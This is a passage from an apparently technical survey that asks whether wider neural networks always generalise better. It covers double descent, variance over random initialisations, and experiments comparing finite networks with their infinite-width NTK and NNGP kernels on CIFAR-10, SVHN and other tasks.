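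The simplest model with this behaviour is random-feature regression: a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay frozen at random values, so that training sets only the $w$ output weights. With fewer features than training examples, the model generally cannot match every label. When $w=n$, exactly one choice of output weights does so. It usually involves large weights that nearly cancel at the training points and produce wild predictions elsewhere. Beyond the threshold many choices fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. Simon and colleagues give an approximate formula for the mean squared test error on this side of the threshold, without a ridge:

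$$E(w) \approx A + B\,\frac{n}{w-n}.$$

Here $A$ is the error of kernel regression with infinitely many features, and $B$ combines the label noise with the part of the target that remains unlearned after $n$ examples. Neither depends on $w$. With 1,000 training examples, the factor multiplying $B$ falls from 10 at 1,100 features to 1 at 2,000 and 0.01 at 101,000, so each feature added past the peak lowers the test error.

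For networks with $K$ outputs trained on the squared loss, *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) places the threshold at about $Kn$ parameters. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, that would be 500,000 parameters, fewer than any of the four networks of Zhang and colleagues had. The peak is not always visible. In the experiments of *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), test error on handwritten digits fell steadily with width when the labels were unaltered, and a clear peak appeared only after the experimenters corrupted 10% or 20% of them. A suitable penalty on large weights can also remove the peak.

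So premise 1 has good support in practice and an exact explanation in simple models. For real networks, there is still no complete theory of double descent, according to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026). A second descent does not establish premise 2, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explicitly warns against taking double descent to mean that larger models always generalise better.

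### Variance over random initialisations

Two networks with the same width and training set but different random starting weights end up computing different functions. Let $f(x)$ be the prediction of one trained network and $\bar f(x)$ the average over all starting weights. The expected squared error at an input with label $y$ then splits in two:

$$\big\langle (f(x)-y)^2\big\rangle = \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 + \big\langle (f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big\rangle,$$

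where the angle brackets average over starting weights. The cross term drops out because $f-\bar f$ averages to zero. The first part is the squared bias, which here includes any error due to the training set being small. The second is the variance over initialisations.

In the kernel regime, the variance falls as one over the width. A network there predicts by regression with its own empirical NTK, which differs from the infinite NTK by random amounts of order $1/\sqrt w$. Write the matrix of similarities between training points as $K+\delta K/\sqrt w$ and the vector of similarities to a new input as $k+\delta k/\sqrt w$. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, substitute these into the regression formula and get

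$$f_w(x) = f_\infty(x) + \frac{1}{\sqrt w}\Big[\delta k^\top K^{-1}y - k^\top K^{-1}\,\delta K\,K^{-1}y\Big] + O(1/w).$$

The bracket has mean zero, and its typical size doesn't depend on the width. Predictions therefore scatter around those of the limit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt w$, and squaring gives a variance of order $1/w$. (The derivation assumes a network whose output starts at zero. Otherwise the remainder of the initial function adds variance that width does not remove.)

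Averaging the predictions of $M$ independently initialised networks divides the variance by $M$, so an ensemble of 20 removes 95% of it. Widening one network twentyfold has the same effect on the variance, but in a deep fully connected network it multiplies the number of weights by about 400, compared with 20 for the ensemble.

The effect of finite width on the bias is less certain. The $O(1/w)$ remainder in the formula does not average to zero, so it moves $\bar f$ slightly away from $f_\infty$. This shift can raise or lower the squared error by an amount of order $1/w$, the same order as the variance. Atanasov and colleagues show that this change is negligible once the limit's own error is down to order $1/w$. When the limit has a larger error, a finite network could in principle gain more from a lower bias than it loses to variance.

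Random-feature regression without a ridge avoids this complication. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved under weak assumptions that an infinite ensemble of such models, each with more features than examples, makes exactly the same predictions as a single model with infinitely many features, so the whole term $B\,n/(w-n)$ is variance. For trained networks, the evidence is experimental. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that bias and variance both fell as width increased. The variance due to the choice of training examples stopped changing once the networks were large enough, while the variance due to initialisation kept shrinking.

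### Tests on trained networks

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, tested whether variance explains the second descent. They trained fully connected networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images that they had first compressed to ten numbers each, with 20 random starts per width. Test error peaked sharply at the threshold and then fell slowly. For large networks they fitted

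$$\text{test error} = 0.054 + 6.4\,N^{-1/2} - 49\,N^{-3/4},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The curve gives an error of 6.6% at 100,000 parameters, 5.9% at a million and 5.4% in the limit. Since $N$ grows as the square of the width, $N^{-1/2}$ is the $1/w$ law again. When they averaged the 20 networks at each width, the test error became nearly flat beyond the threshold. Almost all the extra error of the narrower networks was therefore variance.

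The decomposition above is for squared error, but Geiger and colleagues extend it to classification with an informal argument. A random deviation in the output shifts the boundary between the two classes a little. The effects of opposite shifts on the error rate cancel to first order when averaged, so the average error rate rises with the square of the shift, which again gives $1/w$.

Their second experiment supports premise 1 but casts some doubt on premise 2. They trained convolutional networks with 2 to 2,048 channels on CIFAR-10, and the networks first fitted the data at 24 to 28 channels. Single networks reached about 67% to 72% accuracy with 40 to 64 channels, and the widest reached about 77.5%. But an ensemble of 20 networks with 64 channels each reached 80.7%, the best result in the experiment. By the $1/w$ law, a single network with 1,280 channels should have about the same variance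 as that ensemble. If width only reduced variance, the two should have performed about equally. The gap of three percentage points suggests that the bias grew with width, although the law is exact only for very wide networks. Geiger and colleagues suggested that this may be because the kernels of finite networks change during training.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, generalised the $1/w$ law. If a network has a well-behaved infinite-width limit and the loss depends smoothly on the network's predictions, then the test loss at large width is $L_\infty + c/w$ plus smaller terms, where $L_\infty$ is the loss of the infinite network. This holds whatever the data or architecture. They tested it on fully connected and convolutional networks with about 100 training examples and much larger widths. The difference between the test loss and $L_\infty$ fell as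 a power of width, with an exponent close to 1 across datasets, architectures and loss functions.

The agreement is impressive, but it supports premise 2 only weakly. The general argument does not determine the sign of $c$, and if $c$ is negative, the loss would rise towards its limit as width increases. Small datasets and small learning rates also keep networks close to the kernel regime, where variance is the main effect of finite width.

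Bahri and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from what happens when data are plentiful and the network is too small to fit them. In that case, extra parameters let the network divide the input space more finely, and the loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent that depends on the dataset. Much of the familiar evidence that bigger is better may come from networks of this kind. In *The Depth Delusion* (2026), for example, widening 16-layer transformers (the architecture of most language models) from 256 to 1,536 lowered the loss steadily from 3.93 to 3.05. A language model trained on more text than it can memorise is too small to fit its data, so such results bear on premise 1 only indirectly.

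### A proof for fixed features

Simon and colleagues proved a "wider is better" inequality for random-feature regression that comes close to premises 1 and 2 together. With the ridge $\delta$, the only setting to tune, at its best value for each size, their estimate of the test error never rises as $n$ or the number of features $w$ grows, so infinitely many features are best. The estimate strictly falls if the features can learn any part of the target.

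The kernel that the model approaches with infinitely many features has eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns from which one can build the target. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that measures how readily the kernel learns it. In the estimate, a model captures the patterns whose eigenvalues lie well above a threshold $\gamma$ and misses those well below. The threshold depends on $n$, $w$ and $\delta$, and it alone determines the bias (averaged here over both training sets and random features). The proof then adds features and raises the ridge just enough to keep $\gamma$ the same, so the bias doesn't change and the variance falls. The best ridge for the larger model must do at least as well as this one.

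Several assumptions stand behind the result:

- The features are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- Test error stays the same if random Gaussian values replace the actual values of the eigenfunctions.
- The ridge is the best one for each size of model. At a fixed ridge, error can still rise with $w$ near the double-descent peak.

The inequality is a theorem about the estimate, and Simon and colleagues derived that estimate without full rigour. The estimate closely matched their measurements on 256 CIFAR-10 images with random ReLU features. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) has since proved bounds on the error of such estimates at finite sizes.

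The fixed feature map matters most for the wider argument. Adding random features changes only how accurately a finite sample of them approximates the ideal kernel. That kernel's eigenvalues and the target's decomposition into its eigenfunctions are the same at every width, and the proof relies on this to hold $\gamma$ constant. In a network that trains its hidden layers, the features depend on the labels and on the width. A network with 200 neurons might adapt most of them to whatever distinguishes dogs from horses, while one with 200,000 in the kernel regime barely changes them. Widening the network then replaces one kernel with another, and the proof does not rule out that the new one is worse for the task. The theorem also does not establish premise 3, because the limit with frozen hidden layers is regression with the NNGP kernel, not the NTK.

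*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to ensembles. When the ridge penalty is tuned to its best value, adding models or giving each model more features always lowers the error. But if the total number of features is fixed, dividing them among more models always raises the lowest achievable error, though only slightly while each model still has many more features than there are training examples. Ruben and colleagues confirmed this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 1,024 features in total.

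This result implies that no ensemble of small random-feature models can beat a well-tuned large model that has more features in total than the ensemble. Yet Geiger and colleagues found that an ensemble of 64-channel networks beat much larger single networks. Ruben and colleagues argue that such exceptions in deep networks must come from feature learning, because networks in the kernel regime reduce to kernel methods. That inference requires the networks to be well tuned. Geiger and colleagues did not tune a ridge at each width, so the single networks may have lost because they overfit.

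### When finite networks fall behind

These results compare widths at a given number of training examples. Atanasov and colleagues tested how the comparison changes as that number grows. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with widths from 30 to 2,150 on 30 to 10,000 examples. The target was a polynomial of degree 1 to 4 that depended on a single direction in the ten-dimensional input. For every combination of settings, they trained 400 networks, pairing each of 20 training sets with each of 20 random starts, so that they could separate the variance due to each. They also varied a factor $\alpha$ that scales the output. A large $\alpha$ keeps a network in the kernel regime, and a small one makes its hidden layers change more.

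The networks with large $\alpha$ always had higher test error than regression with the infinite NTK, and the gap widened with more data. Averaging 20 of these networks nearly closed the gap, so the cause was variance over initialisations. Atanasov and colleagues recorded the number of training examples at which this variance makes up half of the test error. That number grew roughly as $\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the width, so making a network a hundred times wider raises it only about tenfold.

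The after-kernel, which is the empirical NTK of a trained network, explains this early onset. Regression with a network's own after-kernel reproduced the network's test error almost exactly at every value of $\alpha$. After-kernels vary between random initialisations, with a variance of order $1/w$ that more data does not remove. The infinite NTK's error on these tasks falls as $n^{-2}$, so it matches this variance when $n^{-2}$ is about $1/w$, or $n$ is of order $\sqrt w$. Beyond that point, the infinite network's error keeps falling while the finite network's levels off.

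The square root is specific to easy targets like these polynomials, each of which is an eigenfunction of the infinite NTK. If the limit's error falls as $n^{-\beta}$, the same reasoning implies that variance starts to dominate at a training set size that scales as $w^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, making the network 100 times wider would increase that size by a factor of 10,000. On harder tasks, finite networks may therefore be able to train on much more data before variance dominates.

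Stronger feature learning also delays the onset. With a small $\alpha$, the kernel grows a large component in the direction of the labels during training. This component is much the same for every random initialisation, so the random part of the kernel matters less. Networks with small $\alpha$ had lower error than those with large $\alpha$ before and after the onset. They also beat the infinite NTK over a middle range of dataset sizes, but with enough data they too fell behind it.

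In a test at width 100, Atanasov and colleagues averaged the after-kernels of many networks and ran a single regression with the result. For networks in the kernel regime, this gave a lower error than averaging the networks' predictions. For networks with strong feature learning, there was little difference between the two methods. The group also trained residual networks to classify CIFAR-10 images as animals or vehicles. Feature learning again lowered the error, and ensembling again helped the kernel-regime networks more.

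### What would refute premise 2 or premise 3

In the middle range of dataset sizes, finite networks that fitted their training data had lower error than the NTK limit. This contradicts the conclusion, so at least one premise fails. Which one depends on how $\alpha$ changes as the network widens. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, the limit is the NTK and premise 3 holds. The error must then rise somewhere between the successful finite network and the limit, which contradicts premise 2. If $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt w$, the output factor becomes $1/w$ and the features keep moving at any width, so premise 3 fails instead.

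Premise 2 would be directly challenged if, of two networks both wide enough to fit the training data, the wider had reliably higher test error. The difference must exceed the variation between random starts and persist when each width is tuned separately, since a learning rate that suits 64 channels may be wrong for 1,024. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) report that test error rises with width. If an ensemble's error rises with width, its bias is growing, but single networks could still be improving if their variance falls faster. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that width can be harmful by a related measure, how much networks forget when they train on a sequence of tasks. Greater width reduced forgetting when feature learning was weak and increased it when feature learning was strong.

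Test error alone cannot refute premise 3, which is about what a network becomes as its width grows. The relevant evidence is how much the kernel changes during training. If its relative change stays the same size as the width grows, under the parameterisation and training length that people actually use, then the network is not approaching the NTK limit. The NTK limit could still have a lower test error than such a network, so comparing their test errors would still be necessary.

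## Infinite-width kernels and finite networks trained on the same data

Researchers can compute the infinite-width NTK exactly, so they can train a finite network and its infinitely wide counterpart on the same images and compare their test errors. If a finite network that fits its training data beats a well-tuned kernel, the NTK limit is not best for that task and dataset size. A win for the kernel is weaker evidence, because the comparison covers only one finite width and one training recipe, and another width might still do better. Both results have occurred on CIFAR-10, sometimes within a single study.

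### Plain convolutional networks against their kernels

In 2019 Arora and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 1,024 channels on CIFAR-10 and ran regression with the infinite-width NTK of each architecture. They used the squared loss for both. They did not use data augmentation, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each channel during training. For each network they tried three learning rates, averaged three runs at each rate and reported the best average.

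The networks came in two versions, which turn the last layer's maps of responses into ten class scores in different ways. A network without pooling gives every position in every map its own output weight. A network with global average pooling first averages each map over all positions, so the output layer receives one number per channel. The test accuracies were as follows, with the output layer included in the count of layers:

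| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

With pooling, the network is 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the kernel at every depth except the shallowest, where the kernel is almost 7 points more accurate. Without pooling, the kernel is more accurate up to six layers, but the network is 11.5 points more accurate at 21 layers. Extra layers raised the unpooled network's accuracy by almost 16 points, while its kernel's accuracy varied by no more than two. The three-layer network without pooling never fitted all its training images, even after 3,000 passes through them, so its row in the table does not compare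 two methods that both fit their data.

Pooling raised the kernel's accuracy by 6 to 13 points because it lets the kernel compare every position in one image with every position in the other, so a dog on the left can match a dog on the right. Without pooling, the kernel computes the similarity of two images by comparing only matching positions, such as their top left corners, and summing the results.

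Arora and colleagues concluded from the gap at greater depths that "finite width has its benefits". The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the networks differed from the limit in more than width. They were trained on small random batches with finite step sizes, and a high enough learning rate can take a network out of the kernel regime at any width.

### Three architectures and a common baseline

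In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these influences by starting from a base case that keeps a network as close to its kernel as practical training allows and changing one practice at a time. They studied three architectures: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons, an eight-layer convolutional network with 512 channels and no pooling, and the same convolutional network with global average pooling.

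In the base case, a network trains on the squared loss with a small constant learning rate, no higher than an estimate of the critical value for linear behaviour. It has no weight decay or augmentation, and training continues until it fits over 99% of a sample of the training images. Lee and colleagues held back 5,000 training images to choose settings, including the ridge for the kernels. They ran every experiment in both the standard and the NTK parameterisation. These are the main accuracies for the NTK parameterisation:

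| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| Ensemble of 64 base networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| Network with weight decay and large learning rate | 55.1% | 76.9% | 82.4% |
| The same with early stopping | 55.4% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Infinite NTK | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| Base network, whitened images | 44.9% | 61.4% | 83.8% |
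| Infinite NTK, whitened images | 59.7% | 69.8% | 83.2% |

In the base case, the kernel is 12 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network and 6 points more accurate than the unpooled convolutional network, but almost 4 points less accurate than the pooled one. The standard parameterisation gives the same order, with base accuracies of 47.8% for the fully connected network, 56.7% for the unpooled convolutional network and 80.3% for the pooled one.

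The pooled result casts doubt on premise 2, the claim that the improvement with width never reverses. Lee and colleagues found that wider pooled networks did better across the widths they tried. In theory, though, a network in the base case approaches the NTK limit as its width grows, and the limit scores only 77.0% even with a tuned ridge. If the theory applies to these training settings, accuracy must begin to fall at some width beyond those tested, and extrapolating from the tested widths would give the wrong conclusion about the limit.

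Regression with the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, scored 58.6%, 66.7% and 78.0% on the three architectures. These scores are about the same as the NTK's or slightly better. With whitening and augmentation, the best fixed kernel for each architecture was an NNGP kernel. Training the hidden layers therefore brought no clear gain on CIFAR-10 at infinite width in the kernel regime.

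### What averaging removes

Unlike a single finite network's predictions, an infinite-width kernel's don't vary with the random initialisation. Averaging the predictions of 64 fully connected networks raised accuracy from 46.2% to 58.1%, almost exactly that of the kernel. Subtracting a single network's initial function, which removes one source of this variance, raised its accuracy to 51.7%. So the fully connected kernel was more accurate than a single network because it doesn't depend on a random draw, and there is no sign that it learned a better function than the average of the networks.

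For convolutional networks, the ensemble beats the kernel by 4.5 points without pooling and by 8 with it. Geiger and colleagues had seen the same difference between the two kinds of architecture. Without pooling, single networks do worse than the kernel, but their average prediction does better, at 71.3% against the kernel's 66.8%. Lee and colleagues also trained the linear approximations of these networks, and an ensemble of those reached only 65.5%, close to the kernel. The architecture and the number of channels were the same, so the difference between the two ensembles must come from the nonlinear part of training. (In the standard parameterisation this difference was under three points.) Networks with 512 channels had therefore moved away from the kernel regime even with a small learning rate and no weight decay, and this helped them.

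Lee and colleagues could not make the same check with pooling because the linearised pooled networks trained too slowly. After 14 million steps, these networks had fitted fewer than 90% of the training images, and their test accuracy was about 70%.

### Weight decay and large learning rates

The network without pooling gained the most from ordinary training practices. In the NTK parameterisation, a large learning rate alone left its accuracy at 60.7%, and weight decay alone raised it to 61.3%. Using both raised it to 76.9%, ten points above the kernel, and early stopping added another half point. The network with 76.9% accuracy still fitted its training data, so it is a fair counterexample to the claim that no network that does so can beat the infinite-width limit.

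Weight decay takes a network out of the kernel regime however wide it is. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta \ell - \lambda\theta.$$

If the first term were zero, the weights would shrink as $e^{-\lambda t}$, and at any width each would lose 63% of its initial value by time $1/\lambda$. Fitting the labels moves each weight by only about $1/\sqrt{w}$, so in a wide network decay moves the weights far more. The random initial weights shrink while the loss keeps restoring whatever part of the weights helps to fit the labels, so a kernel computed from these weights cannot stay constant.

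A ridge in kernel regression corresponds to a penalty on the distance between a network's weights and their starting values, which holds the network near its linear approximation. When Lee and colleagues trained finite networks with this penalty, accuracy stayed flat as they strengthened it, then fell once the networks could no longer fit the data well.

Large learning rates change the kernel in another way, also at any width. When the rate is moderately above the critical one, training is unstable at first, but a real network can move to a region where its output is less sensitive to its weights. This lowers the kernel's largest eigenvalue until training becomes stable.

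Early stopping by itself does not break the correspondence. Stopping a kernel's gradient descent at time $t$ has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge proportional to $1/t$, and Lee and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, so the kernels with a tuned ridge already had an equivalent of early stopping. Early stopping helped the unpooled network greatly only in combination with weight decay, when it raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.9%.

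A finite network trained outside the kernel regime doesn't always outperform its kernel. The same practices raised the fully connected network's accuracy from 46.2% to 55.4%, still below its kernel's 58.3%. Some of that gap is due to the squared loss, which Lee and colleagues chose because it gives kernels a closed-form solution. With cross-entropy and the same tuning, the network reached 59.0%, slightly above the kernel.

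### A network with a best width

For most architectures that Lee and colleagues tried, accuracy rose steadily with width, but the unpooled convolutional network in the NTK parameterisation was most accurate at an intermediate width. Every width gave the network more than enough parameters to fit the data, so the peak is unrelated to double descent. Lee and colleagues searched over learning rates and strengths of weight decay, so the decline past the peak is unlikely to come just from using a narrow network's settings on a wide one.

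Their proposed explanation is based on the fact that when an object in an image moves five pixels to the right, a convolutional layer's responses move with it. Without pooling, this property does not affect the predictions of the infinite-width limit, because the kernel compares only matching positions and would be the same for a network with separate filters at each position. A finite network can use the property, but perhaps only when it is far from the kernel regime.

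Lee and colleagues tested this conjecture by shifting and cropping the test images. A wide unpooled network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of position. A narrower unpooled network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, and the pooled network was the most robust. A plausible explanation is that extra width reduces the unpooled network's variance but also reduces the benefit it gets from its architecture, and that past some width the second effect outweighs the first. Premise 2 is false under this training recipe.

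### Whitening and augmentation

How the experimenter prepares the images can matter as much as the choice between network and kernel. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so most of the variation between images lies in a few broad patterns such as overall brightness. ZCA whitening evens this out. It finds the principal directions of the training images and divides the data along direction $i$ by

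$$\sqrt{D_i + \epsilon\,\bar D},$$

where $D_i$ is the variance in that direction, $\bar D$ is the average variance and $\epsilon$ controls the strength. With $\epsilon = 0$ every direction ends up with equal variance, and this harmed kernels and networks alike. With a tuned $\epsilon$, the pooled kernel rose from 77.0% to 83.2%.

Whitening also improved the pooled network, to 83.8%, or 84.9% in the standard parameterisation, but its lead over the kernel shrank from about 3.5 points to between 0.5 and 1.7. The lower figure is about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Whitening uses the training images but not their labels, so most of the original gap was not evidence that a good kernel has to depend on the labels. The best pooled networks and kernels may still differ, because an ensemble of networks on unwhitened images scored 85.2%, and the comparison does not combine whitening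 with weight decay and a large learning rate.

Data augmentation favours finite networks. With flipped and cropped copies of the images, weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping, the three networks reached 69.4%, 85.6% and 86.7% accuracy. A network can train on a new random copy of each image on every pass through the data, but each extra copy enlarges a kernel's matrix. Lee and colleagues therefore ran separate regressions on 32 or 50 altered versions of the training set and averaged the predictions. The NTKs then reached 61.5%, 70.5% and 83.7%. The fully connected kernel, which had clearly outperformed its network in the base case, was now almost eight points behind. Part of this gap could have come from running the regressions separately, which ignores similarities between images in different versions of the training set.

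### Small training sets

Kernels have their best results when data are scarce. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, compared pooled convolutional kernels with ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, on small random subsets of CIFAR-10. They repeated each comparison 20 times and tested on all 10,000 test images. Of their kernels, the one with 14 convolutional layers did best at every size:

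| Training images | ResNet-34 | 14-layer kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59% | 15.33% |
| 40 | 19.52% | 21.34% |
| 160 | 28.30% | 30.48% |
| 320 | 33.15% | 36.57% |
| 640 | 41.66% | 42.63% |
| 1,280 | 49.14% | 48.86% |

The kernel's lead grows to 3.4 points at 320 images and disappears by 1,280. The differences at the smallest and largest training sizes in the table are about as large as their standard errors, so the two methods are level at 1,280 images. At that size, the kernels with 5, 8 and 11 layers do worse than ResNet-34, the 5-layer kernel by almost two points.

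ResNet-34 differs from the finite version of this kernel because it has shortcut connections and was trained with weight decay, so the experiment compares two practical methods and doesn't isolate the effect of width. The scoring favoured the network, because the experimenters reported the highest test accuracy it reached during training. However, they used default settings that had not been chosen for a training set of 40 images.

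In the same study, the network and kernel performed more similarly on 90 small classification tasks from the UCI collection, mostly tables of measurements. Half the tasks have fewer than about 600 examples, and none has more than 5,000. The NTK averaged 81.95% accuracy, against 81.02% for fully connected networks with 512 neurons per layer in the NTK parameterisation. The kernel did better on 52 tasks and worse on 25. Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel benefits from having no random initialisation, which is consistent with the ensembling results for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

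Tuning may explain part of that one-point advantage. The experimenters chose among 105 settings for the kernel, including how many lower layers to freeze, but among only 20 for each type of network. They also used the kernel in a support vector machine, and training this kind of classifier is not known to be equivalent to training an infinitely wide network.

### Kernels with millions of examples

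Kernel regression takes so much computation and memory that for a long time no one could test these kernels on large datasets. The matrix of similarities between examples grows with the square of the number of examples, and the time to solve the regression exactly grows with the cube. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the work over many machines and replaced the exact solution with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only needs to multiply by the matrix repeatedly. Their largest matrix covered five million examples and took up about 100 terabytes.

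With this method, they could fit a single regression to 20 versions of every CIFAR-10 image, a total of one million images, without the averaging shortcut. The table compares their kernels with the best finite networks of the same type from earlier studies, all with augmentation. Myrtle is a ten-layer convolutional architecture with pooling.

| Architecture | Kernel, 20 versions of each image | Finite network |
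|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Myrtle | 91.2% | 96.0% |

The earlier shortcut had given 62.4% for the fully connected kernel and 73.2% for the unpooled one, so it had lowered the unpooled kernel's accuracy by about eight points. The 91.2% was the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method at the time. Yet the finite network is more accurate in every row, by more than four points. The exact margins mean little, because the studies did not all use the same alterations and the networks also benefited from weight decay and large learning rates.

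Adlam and colleagues also trained kernels on CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic dataset. With 1.6 million training examples, the Myrtle kernel scored 89.5% on new images from CIFAR-5m, and a ResNet-18 from an earlier study scored 89.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% without augmentation, between the 43.1% and 45.4% that others had reported for two finite architectures. These results show that a large fixed kernel can roughly match the accuracy of some finite networks, but they are no evidence about width, because the networks' architectures differ from the kernel's.

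Results outside image tasks were mixed. On a task of predicting the biological activity of molecules, a kernel for graph networks had an average precision of 0.265. Two plain finite graph networks had 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method then known had 0.301. On a protein task with six ways of dividing the data, the kernel beat the best earlier result on three and did worse on the other three.

### Comparisons since 2024

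*Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024) reports 94.5% on CIFAR-10 for a kernel method, 3.3 points above Adlam and colleagues' result. Unlike the infinite NTK, which is fixed, this method's kernel depends on representations learned from the data. The paper takes the improvement as a sign that infinite-width kernels trail networks mainly because they don't learn representations. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived kernels for infinitely wide networks that do learn features. These kernels had lower test loss on benchmark datasets than the fixed kernels of the lazy regime. Finite width can't explain that difference, because both kinds of kernel describe infinitely wide networks.

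Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes that feature learning explains the gap. In the paper's experiments, NTKs did worse than finite networks even when the networks could not learn features. Sernau attributes at least part of the gap to the optimiser, since the standard infinite-width limit assumes plain gradient descent. A new limit based on rules like those of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, closed the gap in the same experiments. The two explanations are compatible. A change of optimiser cannot explain why Lee and colleagues' unpooled networks gained almost six points over their linear approximations under plain stochastic gradient descent, but other gaps could have a different cause.

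In a recent test on a very different task, the infinite-width kernel had lower error than the finite network. *Kernel Reboot* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) fitted both to a single photograph of flowers, as a function from pixel coordinates to colours, and used them to fill in a missing disc. The infinite NTK scored 20.2 decibels and the finite network 17.1, so the kernel had about half the squared error. Mallak and colleagues nevertheless judged the network's picture to look better, because it continued the texture of the flowers into the gap while the kernel produced a blur. The test is a weak basis for ranking the methods, because it used only one photograph and trained the network for only 1,000 steps, while the kernel solution represents unlimited training.

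### Why one accuracy at one dataset size cannot settle the question

The pooled kernel did better than the network at 320 CIFAR-10 images, and the two were about even at 1,280. At 50,000 images, Arora and colleagues' plain pooled networks with four or more layers beat kernels of the same depth by 5 to 7 points. The three results involve different networks, so they do not form a single curve, but they suggest that networks make better use of additional data than kernels do. If so, a kernel's win on a small dataset may not predict which method will do better on a larger one.

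Dataset size alone does not determine which method performs better. In *Is deeper better?*, Mori and Ueda (2020) used random lists of numbers as inputs and changed only the rule for labeling them. When the label was the sign of a single number in the list, the NTK did about as well as finite networks or somewhat worse. When it was the sign of the product of two or three numbers, the NTK failed almost completely, while finite networks learned the rule. A ranking of the two methods on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects how well the kernel's built-in measure of similarity suits those ten classes.

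A single score also combines a method's variance with the quality of its average prediction, and a method can do better on one and worse on the other, as the unpooled networks did. Only learning curves measured with the same settings for both methods can show how the ranking changes with more data.

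## The 2022 study of Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran

Vyas and colleagues measured learning curves of this kind in 2022 for a convolutional network, its empirical NTK and its infinite NTK. As the amount of data grew, the network's test error fell faster than either kernel's. When they fixed the number of images and widened the network, its error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite NTK. Both results are evidence against the NTK limit being best, but they depend a good deal on the learning rate.

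### Three models that share a limit

A network may beat a kernel for reasons unrelated to width, such as training on a different loss or using a learning rate at which the kernel would diverge. To remove these differences, Vyas and colleagues used the NTK parameterisation, the squared loss with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for all three of their models. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each step. In the main experiment, that fraction is 0.9, the learning rate is 4.0, and each step uses 200 images.

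The kernels therefore train step by step, as the network does. For the empirical NTK, the optimiser adjusts the parameters of the network's linear approximation, with the initial function subtracted so that the output starts at zero. The infinite NTK has no finite set of parameters, so Vyas and colleagues ran the same optimiser on the linear equations that relate the kernel matrix to the labels. They also solved these equations directly with the best ridge penalty, but this gave a higher test error, so step-by-step training did not put the kernels at a disadvantage.

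As the width goes to infinity, the three models must converge to the same test error. The standard proof covers gradient descent without momentum, and Vyas and colleagues rely on later work that extends it to small random batches and momentum. Any difference in performance between the network and the infinite NTK therefore requires finite width.

The shared settings also weaken two rival explanations. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) argues that finite networks may beat kernels partly because they can train at rates too high for their linear approximations. In the main experiment the kernels converged at the same rate the network used, so the network was training below the critical value. The network's kernel changes during training, though, so a rate that is safe at the start could in principle become unsafe later. Sernau's explanation, that networks gain from optimisers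 such as Adam, does not apply either, because the network and the kernels used the same optimiser.

Vyas and colleagues compared the network only with its own NTKs. Some other kernel might do as well as the network, but that would not be evidence about whether the network behaves like its infinite-width limit.

### Dogs, horses and house numbers

In one task, Vyas and colleagues classified images from CIFAR-5m as dogs or horses. In another, they classified digits from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as odd or even. Each task has more than 600,000 images. Using only two classes kept the kernel computations manageable.

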